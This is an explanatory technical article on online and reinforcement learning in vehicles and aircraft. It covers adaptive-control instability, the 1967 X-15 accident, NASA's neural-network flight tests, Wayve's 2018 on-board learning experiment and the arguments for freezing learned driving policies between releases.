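# Online and reinforcement learning in deployed vehicles, and the case for freezing or limiting it

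## How a vehicle's experience can change the way it later drives

A vehicle learns in service when events on its past trips change how it drives on later ones. This is useful because roads and drivers differ, and no test programme covers everything that happens in traffic. But the vehicle may then no longer drive as it did when an engineer or regulator tested it, and the dispute over freezing or limiting such learning starts from this problem.

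A *policy* is the rule that turns what the vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration. It can be one line of arithmetic that keeps a gap to the car ahead, but it is often a neural network, a long chain of calculations with many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. *Training* means adjusting the parameters until the output improves. In imitation learning, they are adjusted until the policy's output matches examples of correct driving, usually a human's. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses scores instead of correct examples. The policy acts, a formula gives the result a score called the reward (for example, adding points for progress and subtracting them for a hard stop), and the training procedure shifts the parameters towards actions that scored better. The policy therefore has to try different actions, and some of them will be mistakes.

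In *online learning*, a model's parameters change in response to data that arrive while the system is operating. A *frozen policy* has parameters that cannot change between approved releases. Regulators also use the word "frozen". According to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, the French expert at a United Nations working party on vehicle rules welcomed the principle that "software should be validated and then frozen".

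People often confuse RL with online learning, but RL is defined by the signal used for training, whereas online learning is defined by when and where training happens. Either can occur without the other. The robotaxi company Waymo uses RL in a simulator, where its driving model receives rewards and penalties, and the improved model reaches the road only after a safety review, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A cruise control that adapts to its owner's preferred following distance learns online without rewards.

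### Three loops from experience to driving

The fastest learning loop runs on board and changes the vehicle's parameters during a trip. An event at one junction can therefore alter what the car does at the next, and nobody can inspect the new parameters before the car uses them. Adaptive controllers work this way, and their instability was a problem in aircraft long before anyone tried them in learned driving.

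A slower form of learning keeps settings in one car from trip to trip. Kia's owner's manual page *Based on driving style* describes a cruise-control mode that applies the driver's own following distance, acceleration and reaction speed, and learns only while the human is driving. Hyundai's *Smart Cruise Control settings* describes a similar mode that "continuously learns" whenever the driver drives. Both makes keep the learned levels when the driver switches the mode off. Two cars that were identical when they left the factory can therefore come to follow traffic differently, depending on their owners.

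In the third loop, *fleet learning*, a company collects experience from many vehicles, trains on it centrally and sends the result back to all of them. At Waymo, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company then generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained driving system goes through simulation and a safety check before release. In fleets that still carry a human, a *takeover*, when a driver or supervisor takes control from the automated system, can mark an event worth collecting. The delay between an event and a change in behaviour is one release cycle, after which the change reaches every car.

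That delay gives engineers time to test the new version against the old one and look for a *regression*, a situation that the old version handled and the new one fails. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes applying the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as to the driver's original readiness. Training on new events can cause regressions by erasing older skills. This is a problem for anyone who repeatedly updates a driving planner, and researchers built the benchmark *ContinualDrive* (2026) for planners updated in this way.

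Only the first two loops are online learning in the strict sense. In fleet learning, the data arrive during operation, but the parameters change elsewhere, and each car can run a frozen policy between releases. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction for aircraft, separating "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which is dynamic in operation. The agency avoids the term "on-line learning" because readers might think it means learning over the Internet. A manufacturer may retrain a learned system on in-service data, but every new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself.

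The Kia and Hyundai cruise controls barely count as learning under that distinction. A manufacturer can limit the following distance and test the car at both ends of the range, but it cannot do the same for every combination of a million network weights.

Some policy writing blurs the distinction between a car that learns on board and one with a frozen policy. The intergovernmental International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI code in an automated vehicle may reconfigure itself using data from its own operation, so that a certificate would apply to software that no longer exists. The report names no vehicle that does this when it makes the point. This would be a serious problem for a car that learns on board, but it does not apply to a car with a frozen policy. Waymo's account of its release cycle includes no step in which a car changes its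 own driving policy.

### Why driving data depend on the driver

Most statistical training assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source. This is roughly true for a program that sorts photographs, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. Driving breaks the assumption because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. If the policy steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera image is taken from nearer the kerb, and if the policy was never trained on images from that position, its next output will probably be worse.

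*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a policy's mistakes can multiply once it is driving. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations an expert driver meets, it would average Tε mistakes over T steps in those situations. When the policy itself drives, the expected number can be as high as T²ε, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, which lead to more mistakes. At five steering decisions a second, a minute of driving has 300 steps, so with an error rate of one in a thousand, Tε is 0.3 mistakes and T²ε is 90. The larger figure is a worst case, and a policy that can recover within a few steps makes far fewer mistakes.

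DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) was tested in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so that bad steering sends the kart over the edge. A human demonstrated the right joystick position for each image, and a simple linear controller learned to reproduce it. Adding more laps of human driving did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and gave the controller no practice in getting back from the edge. With DAgger, the learned controller drove a lap, and the human supplied the correct steering for every image on that lap. These roughly 1,000 examples were added to the earlier ones, and the controller was retrained on the whole set. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off.

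So data from the policy's own driving can be much better than more data from an expert. But the kart had a teacher who supplied the correct action for every awkward position, and a fall did no harm because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track. A car on a public road has no such teacher or reset by default. Without the teacher, an error can prevent the policy from collecting the data needed to correct it. Suppose a policy brakes hard whenever a cyclist comes within three metres. Its records then contain no ordinary pass at that distance, so a new policy trained on those records alone has no example showing that the pass was possible.

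The same dependence complicates testing. In *open-loop testing*, engineers compare the path a policy plans with a recording of a real drive. In *closed-loop testing*, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. A small steering error stays small in a replay because the next frame puts the car back where the recorded driver was, so open-loop testing cannot reveal the compounding that Ross and colleagues describe.

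Retraining a fleet on its own records is a slower form of the same feedback. Ross and colleagues use a mathematical definition of online learning as any sequence of rounds in which an algorithm proposes a policy, observes its loss and may then propose a different one. Under this looser definition, each fleet release is a round. *Performative Prediction* (2020), a paper on models whose use changes the outcomes they predict, examines whether such rounds settle down. In one procedure it analyses, the developer fits the best model to the data the last model produced, deploys it and repeats. The process has settled when a model is the best one for the data its own use generates, because retraining then changes nothing.

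The early theorems guarantee this when the model has little influence on its data and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is smooth and strongly convex, which means shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers a related result: retraining converges if data generated by earlier models make up a small enough part of the new training set. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that retraining can converge even when the model strongly affects outcomes, provided that the outcomes also contain some factor independent of the model and the developer keeps the parameters from growing without limit, through suitable normalisation or regularisation. For a car, the grip of wet asphalt could be such a factor, but not other drivers' readiness to give way to a robotaxi they have learned to recognise.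 The loss of a large driving network does not have this bowl shape, so the theorems suggest which quantities a fleet operator should watch but guarantee little about any actual fleet.

### One setting, adjusted after every trip

A single adjustable number is enough to show how learning can go wrong. Let x be the gap, in seconds, that a car's cruise control tries to keep to the car ahead. The gap that the sensors measure is h·x, where h stands for whatever in the road, the traffic and the car stretches or shrinks the commanded gap. After each trip the car corrects the setting:

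x_new = x + η(target gap − measured gap), with measured gap = h·x

The Greek letter η (eta) is the *step size*, the strength of each correction. The setting stops changing when h·x equals the target, which happens at x* = target/h. Call the remaining distance the error, e = x − x*. Because the target equals h·x*, the correction is η(h·x* − h·x), or −ηh·e, and therefore

e_new = (1 − ηh)·e

Every trip multiplies the error by the same factor. The error dies away if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which means ηh between 0 and 2. Starting from an error of one second, the arithmetic gives:

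| ηh | Factor | After 1 trip | After 2 trips | After 3 trips | After 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.80 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.11 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | −1.20 | 1.44 | −1.73 | 6.19 |
| 2.4 | −1.4 | −1.40 | 1.96 | −2.74 | 28.93 |

At 0.5 the setting moves smoothly to its goal. At 2.2 each correction is in the right direction but so large that the car overshoots by more each time. At 1.8 the process is mathematically stable, and by the tenth trip the error is down to about a tenth of a second. But with a target of two seconds and h = 1, the car keeps a gap of 3 seconds on the first trip, 1.2 on the second and 2.64 on the third. This is *volatility*, meaning unintended change in driving behaviour from one period or version to the next, caused by learning. It can occur even when the learner is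 certain to converge.

The same formula appears in the training of neural networks. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the parameters a step downhill on the loss. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) gives the distance from the optimum after t steps as (1 − ηa)^t times the starting distance, where η is the step size and a is the curvature, which corresponds to h. If the curvature is above 2/η, the swings grow exponentially. In the paper's two-parameter example, training converges with a step size of 0.09 but diverges with 0.11, even though only one of the two directions has crossed the threshold.

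According to the paper, however, the training of real networks typically hovers at the threshold without diverging. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the average curvature along the training path tends toward 2/η. Ordinary training will therefore probably not leave a designer a comfortable margin below the threshold.

Suppose the engineers choose η = 1.2 and test on roads where h = 1. The error shrinks to a fifth on every trip, and the test results look excellent. Then the car moves to stop-and-go traffic, where it closes up late after each halt, and h doubles. The code and step size are the same as in the test, but ηh is now 2.4, so each trip multiplies the error by −1.4. The old setting of 2 seconds produces a measured gap of 4 seconds, and the rule changes the setting to 2 + 1.2 × (2 − 4) = −0.4 seconds, an impossible gap.

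A sensible manufacturer would set a minimum for the setting, say 0.5 seconds. This prevents the absurd value but doesn't stop the setting from swinging. At 0.5, the measured gap is 1 second, so the rule raises the setting to 1.7. At 1.7, the gap is 3.4 seconds, so the rule lowers the setting to 0.5 again. The car alternates between following at 1 second and at 3.4 seconds for as long as the traffic stays like that. A *safety filter*, a separate component that replaces any learned action that would take the vehicle outside a set of states judged safe, could brake whenever the gap became too short, but the setting would keep swinging.

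A smaller step, below 2 divided by the largest h that the car will ever meet, stops the swing itself. Somebody has to know that value, and the evidence for it belongs in the *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Small steps also correct errors slowly. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, the car needs about seven trips to halve an error.

*Drift* is gradual movement away from the conditions that engineers tested, either in the world or in the parameters. A slow rise in h as traffic changes would be drift in the world. The parameters can drift even if the road stays the same, with h = 1. If an ageing sensor overstates the gap by an extra hundredth of a second on every trip, the learning rule adjusts the setting to match. After 100 trips, the true gap has fallen from 2 seconds to about 1, but the measured gap has stayed close to 2, so the car's records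 show no problem. A frozen setting would have kept the true gap at 2 seconds.

Freezing does not protect a car against changes in the world. If h falls by half, the old setting of 2 seconds yields a gap of only 1 second, and the frozen car keeps that gap until someone issues a new release. The learning car, even with the step size that failed when h doubled, widens its gap to 1.6 seconds after one trip and 1.84 seconds after two.

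## An adaptive flight controller and the X-15 accident of 1967

The cruise control in the step-size example became unstable when the same correction began to have twice the effect. Aircraft designers faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. A control surface works by deflecting air, so the same movement turns an aircraft sharply in dense air and hardly at all near the edge of space. A controller decides how far to move the surface by multiplying the error in the aircraft's rotation by a number called the *gain*. A fixed gain high enough to be effective in thin air can cause violent oscillation in dense air.

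The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, met both extremes within about 12 minutes. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet before gliding back to land. Two of the three X-15s had conventional controllers with fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell controller that set its own gains in flight.

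### How the MH-96 set its gains

The MH-96 contained a simple model of how the aircraft should respond. When the pilot moved the stick, the model produced a smoothly changing target rotation rate, with a time constant of half a second in pitch (nose up or down) and a third of a second in roll. The controller compared this target with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and used the result to move the tail surfaces. With a high enough gain, the aircraft followed the model closely at almost any speed or altitude.

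To find the highest usable gain, the controller kept raising it until the loop began to oscillate slightly. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) calls the value at which this happens the critical gain. A circuit called the gain changer monitored the size of the oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep it below a preset level. A later reconstruction writes the gain changer's input as

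y = |filtered controller output| − k_set

where the filter passes only frequencies at which instability would appear, and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when it was negative. Neural-network training often ends up near its stability threshold by itself, but the MH-96 went there by design.

The system flew 65 times, beginning in December 1961, and worked well for most of that time. During re-entry it damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain controllers did, and NASA rated it superior in a 1971 report for flights out of the atmosphere. Its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. When engineers coated one side of the tail with about half an inch of experimental material, the pilots noticed no change in handling.

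But the gain changer relied on a single signal to detect instability, and several other things could alter that signal. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's stick movements could look like oscillation, so the gain fell when there was no instability. Slack in the mechanical linkage absorbed small oscillations, so the gain stayed at its maximum when it should have decreased as the aircraft descended into thicker air.

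The most dangerous error occurred when a large or rapid command pushed the electronics to their limits. This hid the small oscillation from the gain changer, and the gain rose past the critical value. The controller then commanded the tail surfaces to move faster than their limit of about 26 degrees a second. A surface that moves late can strengthen an oscillation it should be damping. The same pair of surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when the controller used all their movement for pitch, none was left for roll. On two flights the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

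### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams launched from the B-52 in the X-15-3 at 10:30:07 that morning. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on, and Adams reported them.

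He continued with the planned experiments. While rocking the wings for one of them, he exceeded the specified bank angles and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing his pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted rotation. The aircraft passed its highest point, above 260,000 feet, at about 10:32:51. Fourteen seconds later he took direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for the tail to work.

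Ground control told Adams at 10:33:25 that he was a little high but in good shape. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, at 10:34:30, but was upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size, and drove the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams died.

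*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the 1967 crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The adaptive system was just one of several things that failed.

The events leading to the accident began with the motor. According to NASA (2015), it was an off-the-shelf part that had worked on earlier flights at lower altitudes, and engineers had assumed without rigorous analysis that it would be acceptable higher up. A frozen controller would have been subject to the same electrical disturbance, but the MH-96 probably made the effects worse because its gain determined when the small rockets switched on. NASA's 1971 report describes an incident in which electrical noise lowered the gains and the automatic rocket control became so poor that the pilot switched to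 manual.

The displays explain more of the spin. Adams's main attitude instrument had a second mode for precise pointing, which he had selected for the experiments, and nothing on it showed which mode was active. Barshi and colleagues find that after he changed to the manual rocket control, his responses fitted the instrument's normal mode. He did not correct the sideways drift. They find no evidence that spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's motion, affected him during the climb or the experiments, though the original accident board and others had speculated that he was prone to it. Barshi and colleagues give more weight to his extreme workload and to ground control, which had clear evidence of a malfunction and could have ended the mission early enough to save the aircraft.

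The adaptive system contributed most to the accident in the last 17 seconds. Adams was out of the spin, but the limit cycle prevented him from raising the nose, and Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from the oscillating control surfaces. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 could oscillate in this way near its maximum gain. Pilots were supposed to switch it off when changing to manual rocket control, which would probably have prevented the limit cycle, but Adams apparently forgot. Protection against a known fault therefore depended on the pilot remembering a step while he was dealing with several other failures.

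Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, give the controller a larger role in the accident. An earlier conference paper by the same three engineers, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes a simulation with a rebuilt MH-96. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, spun and developed a limit cycle, much like the real one. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

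The simulation shows that a large change in a control surface could cause the MH-96 to lose control of the aircraft, but it doesn't establish that such a change happened in 1967. The 80% figure is an assumption, and the team worked from the radio transcript because it had no flight recordings. The NASA review had telemetry, including a record of the gains, and its account includes an ambiguous instrument that the simulation leaves out. The conference paper's claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern adaptive control is therefore too strong. The new controller recovered in the simulation, but the simulation didn't include a pilot who could misread a display.

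### The law that later controllers used

The MH-96 searched for the edge of stability by trial. From the 1970s, researchers developed adaptive controllers whose stability they could prove from equations. In a common design, the controller compares the output y of the *plant* (the engineers' word for whatever is under control) with the output y_m of a reference model. The error is e = y − y_m. The gradient adaptation law then changes the adjustable parameters θ continuously:

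dθ/dt = −γeφ

Here φ stands for the signals that the parameters multiply, and γ is the adaptation rate, which acts as the step size. A parameter changes quickly when both the error and the signal it multiplies are large.

Take a plant that engineers believe obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the control input. They want it to respond to a command r like the faster model dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. The controller uses u = k_r·r − k_y·y, and its two gains adapt by

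dk_r/dt = −γer and dk_y/dt = γey

Substitution shows that the ideal gains are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = 1. To prove stability, engineers define V = e²/2 + [(k_r − 1.5)² + (k_y − 1)²]/γ, which combines the error e with the gains' distance from their ideal values. If the plant equation is exactly right, dV/dt = −3e², so V never increases. The gains therefore stay bounded, and if the command is also bounded, the error goes to zero.

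The proof does not require the gains to reach their ideal values. If the command is constant, the steady-state output matches it whenever k_r = k_y + 0.5. This holds for k_r = 1.5 and k_y = 1, but also for k_r = 10.5 and k_y = 10. The data contain too little information to tell these pairs apart, and the law does not tend to return the gains to the ideal pair.

A little sensor noise is then enough to cause drift. The noise enters both e and y, so the law for k_y contains the noise squared. This square has a positive average even if the noise averages to zero, so k_y creeps upwards, while k_r rises to keep the average output right. The recorded error can stay small throughout. An unbiased sensor thus has much the same effect as the ageing sensor with a growing bias in the earlier example.

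### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed in the early 1980s where this drift can end. They used the plant above, but added fast behaviour that the designer had left out. In the standard notation for such systems, the true plant was

y/u = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The first factor is the designer's equation, and the second is the *unmodelled dynamics*, which might represent an actuator or a flexible structure. Most engineers would have left the second factor out, because it is almost exactly 1 for slow signals and its own transients die out about fifteen times faster than those of the main plant.

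Under the designer's equation, the loop stays stable however large k_y becomes. With the true plant, the loop's stability depends on the polynomial s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k_y. The standard test for a cubic requires 31 × 259 to exceed 229 + 458k_y, so the loop is stable only while k_y is below about 17. The ideal value of 1 is far below that limit, but the adaptation law does not prevent k_y from exceeding it.

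In one simulation, the command was 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). At 16.1 radians a second, the true plant's output lags its input by 180 degrees, so it falls when the input rises. The adaptation law assumes the designer's equation, in which a larger k_r would bring the output closer to the model's. The output instead moved the wrong way, so the law increased k_r further, and k_y rose with it until the loop became unstable. In another simulation, the command was constant, and a sinusoidal disturbance at the output made the loop unstable through the drift described above.

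*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs et al., 1985) concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence on real plants. One could object that no sensible designer would ask for the sinusoidal command, since 16.1 radians a second is more than five times faster than the reference model can follow. The constant command with a disturbance is much harder to dismiss, because it represents ordinary cruising with an imperfect sensor.

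### Four remedies and their costs

With a *dead zone*, the controller stops adapting when the error is small. If a disturbance of size at most D acts on the example plant, dV/dt becomes at most −3e² + D|e|, which can be positive only when the error is below D/3. Switching off adaptation below that level removes the drift but leaves an error of up to D/3 uncorrected. The designer has to know D in advance, because underestimating it allows drift and overestimating it stops useful learning.

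*Leakage* adds a steady pull towards zero, or towards some trusted starting value:

dθ/dt = −γ(eφ + σθ)

The small number σ (sigma) sets the strength of the pull. The pull grows with the parameter's size, so the parameter can no longer grow without limit. But the parameter now stops changing when eφ = −σθ, so some error remains even with perfect sensors. With φ = 1, θ close to 1.5 and σ = 0.01, that error is about 0.015 in magnitude. Leakage also erases correct learning during quiet periods, so the controller may be badly tuned when the next manoeuvre begins.

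*Projection* keeps the parameters inside a set chosen by the designer. If the adaptation law would move a parameter out of the set, the controller removes the part of the change that points outwards. In the Rohrs example, an upper limit of 10 on k_y would keep it below the unstable region. Carmakers can put similar bounds on a driver-assistance setting. Projection does not affect adaptation while the parameters are inside the set, but the designer must know that every point in the set is safe and that the set contains good parameter values. If damage moves the good values outside the set, the controller cannot reach them. Parameters can also drift within the set, perhaps as far as the boundary.

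*Persistent excitation* requires the signals to vary enough, over every time window of some fixed length T, to distinguish every combination of parameters. The integral of φφᵀ over each window must be at least αI, where α is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. In the example, a constant command does not meet this condition. A suitable slow oscillation does, so only the true gains fit and the parameter errors shrink.

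But providing this information requires shaking the vehicle, which wears parts and disturbs passengers. The shaking must also stay at frequencies where the designer's model is accurate. Rohrs's sinusoidal command varied enough to estimate two parameters, but at a frequency where the model was wrong.

None of these remedies deals with a control surface that has reached its limit, which was the X-15's problem. The replacement controller that Dydek and colleagues simulated calculates how much of the error comes from this saturation, subtracts it and adapts only to the rest. The controller therefore no longer changes its parameters as if the gain were wrong when a surface is at full deflection. The method depends on knowing the surface's limits in advance.

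### An adapting neural network on an F-15

In the 2000s NASA flew an adaptive neural network on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter with canards, small extra wings near the nose. A conventional controller used a model of the aircraft to calculate the control-surface movements needed for a desired motion. The network added a correction when the aircraft departed from its reference model, and the network's parameters changed during flight. The rule for updating them included a form of leakage that grew stronger with the error.

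In one series of flights, engineers simulated damage by using software to hold a stabilator, one of the tail's moving surfaces, in a fixed position. Pilots then tried to fly in formation with the network on and off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that the aircraft tended toward pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. A controller can therefore reduce the error it measures in one axis and still make the aircraft harder to fly.

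The second simulated failure was a software change to the canards' response that abruptly made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth reported in 2008 that stability margins were better and the aircraft matched the reference model more closely when the network was adapting. But the network's parameters kept changing as the aircraft manoeuvred, and Bosworth judged that its convergence needed more work. A test pilot who repeated a manoeuvre a few minutes later could therefore have been flying with a slightly different controller.

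A monitor between the network and the control surfaces set a moving window around the network's command, and the window could shift only at a limited rate. Slow changes passed through, but the monitor clipped sudden jumps at the edge of the window. If the command stayed outside the window for too long, the monitor automatically switched the network off and left the conventional controller to fly the aircraft, whereas Adams had to remember to disengage the MH-96 himself. Limiting the size and speed of commands cannot catch everything the network learns wrongly, though, and a modest correction may still lead a pilot to overcorrect.

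NASA gave adaptation a smaller role in the controller for its Space Launch System rocket. An adaptive part adjusts a fixed-gain controller, raising its response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and lowering it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA describes the algorithm as simple, predictable and directly tied to the classical margins that measure how far a control loop is from instability. In 2013 an F/A-18 fighter flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories to test it, including extreme cases. The case for adding it came from past launches. NASA reviewed data from 1990 to 2002 and found that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction.

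## Reinforcement learning on board a real car: Wayve's experiment of 2018

In 2018 the British company Wayve let a car learn to steer from scratch, whereas the adaptive controllers that NASA flew made corrections around a design that engineers already understood. The car's driving policy was a neural network that started with random parameters and improved by RL on the car's own computer. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) reports that the car could follow a lane after 11 short attempts, which took 15 minutes.

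The team describes this as the first use of deep RL (RL with many-layered neural networks) on a full-sized autonomous vehicle. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues had trained a real car by RL in 2007, but they rewarded it for staying close to a GPS track. Wayve's car had only a camera image of the road ahead to follow.

### The road, the car and the reward

Wayve tested a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy received the image from one forward-facing camera on the roof, the car's speed and its steering angle. It output a steering command between −1 and 1 and a target speed, which a conventional controller maintained.

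In one version of the experiment, the policy used the camera image directly. In the other, the image was first compressed by a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which has one network that turns an image into a short list of numbers and another that rebuilds the image from the list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, so the list has to preserve most of what the image shows. The team trained the VAE on board the car, starting with five episodes of random driving.

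The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, so the total reward for an episode corresponded to the distance travelled. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or when the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then put the car back in the centre of the lane while the computer ran 250 training steps in about 25 seconds, so the parameters changed only between episodes.

The driver could also undo an episode that had ended for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, as often happened when another driver wanted to use the road. The software then discarded the episode and restored the previous model.

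Kendall and colleagues compared the two learned policies with random steering and with driving straight ahead at constant speed:

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in test | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | none | none | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead | none | none | none | 11 | 22.7 |
| RL from the camera image | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 | 143.2 |
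| RL with the VAE | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 | no takeover |

Driving straight ahead needed 11 takeovers, so the road required steering. For the two untrained policies, the last column is the length of the road divided by the number of takeovers. The 143.2 metres doesn't fit that formula and is probably the distance the car covered before its single takeover.

The team had first tuned the algorithm in a simulator that generated random country roads. The simulated car learned within 10 episodes, and the VAE made little difference. On the real road, where images were more complicated, the VAE cut the number of episodes needed by two-thirds. The settings chosen in the simulator worked on the real car, but the simulator results did not reliably predict which version would learn faster.

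### How the car learned

Wayve used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DDPG trains two networks together. The *actor*, μ, is the policy, and maps the current state s to an action μ(s). The *critic*, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward that will follow if the car takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

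Later rewards count for less in this total. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, which Wayve set to 0.9. It is unrelated to the adaptation rate that had the same symbol in the flight controllers.

At each step, the car carries out the actor's command plus some random noise. The computer stores the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′ in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past experience. During training, it draws a random batch from the buffer and calculates a target for the critic:

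target = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′))

The target combines the reward the car received with the critic's estimate of all later reward. Suppose the car is moving at 2 metres a second, so r = 2, and the critic estimates that the next state is worth 15. The target is then 2 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.5. If the critic estimated 14 for the current state and action, training adjusts its parameters to bring that estimate closer to 15.5. If the safety driver ends the episode at this step, there is no later reward and the target is 2.

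Training then updates the actor. With θ standing for the actor's parameters, the direction of the update is the average, over the batch, of

∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇_θ μ(s), with a = μ(s)

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes, and the second is the effect of each parameter on the action. If the critic's estimate rises when the car steers slightly further left, the actor's parameters shift so that the car steers further left in that state. The reward doesn't appear in this formula and affects the actor only through the critic, so any error in the critic's slope becomes an error in steering.

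The replay buffer supplies random batches of experience, which are more varied than consecutive camera frames, since those are almost identical. It also lets the computer use each metre of driving many times. Wayve used *prioritised replay*, which selects an experience more often when the critic's last estimate of it was badly wrong.

The noise makes the car try actions that the actor would not have chosen. If a steering command never varies, the critic has no evidence about the alternatives. Wayve used noise that changes gradually:

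x_new = x + k(m − x) + σε

In this equation, x is the current noise, m its long-run average, k the strength of the pull back to that average, and ε a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1. The settings that worked best in the simulator were k = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. On the steering scale from −1 to 1, they produce noise with a standard deviation of about 0.44, almost half the distance from straight ahead to either end.

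The team adjusted the noise for the real car so that the car would behave as it had in simulation. Kendall and colleagues describe a trade-off between useful noise and the comfort of the safety driver, who finds small, quickly fading deviations easier to anticipate. In the simulator, the noise halved every 250 episodes. At that rate it would still have had 97% of its strength after 11 episodes, and the car would have swerved at random almost as much at the end of training as at the beginning. The tests in the table ran without noise or further training, so the car that completed the road with no takeover was running a policy frozen for the test.

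### When value learning diverges

Three conditions together can make the critic's estimates grow without limit. The first is *bootstrapping*, in which the critic's target depends on the critic itself. The second is *off-policy learning*, in which the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Wayve's buffer held driving by earlier versions of the actor, with noise added. The third is *function approximation*. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible camera images, so changing the estimate for one image also changes it for others.

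van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with an example that has only two states and one parameter, w. The estimated value is w in the first state and 2w in the second. Every reward is zero, so the correct answer is w = 0. The first state always leads to the second. If training updates only the first state, its target is γ × 2w, and with a step size η

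w_new = w + η(2γ − 1)w

With Wayve's discount factor of 0.9, this becomes w_new = (1 + 0.8η)w. Both states' estimates depend on w, so raising the first towards its target also raises the second, which raises the target again. With η = 0.1, w grows by 8% with each update and is about 2,200 times its original size after 100 updates.

In the earlier cruise-control example, a smaller step size stopped the swings. Here it only delays the divergence, because 1 + 0.8η is greater than 1 for any positive η. Updating the second state often enough prevents the divergence, since those updates pull w back towards zero. Data from the policy being evaluated provide enough of these updates automatically, because that policy spends most of its time in the second state, but a buffer of older driving does not provide the same balance.

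The example also shows why it is hard to judge long-term stability from a short experiment. Wayve's 11 episodes contained at most 2,750 training steps. If η were 0.0001, w would grow by only about a quarter over that many updates, which an engineer could easily overlook. After 100,000 updates, it would be almost 3,000 times its original size. Wayve's network has many parameters and may have behaved differently, but a car that learned throughout its service life would make far more updates than the Twizy did.

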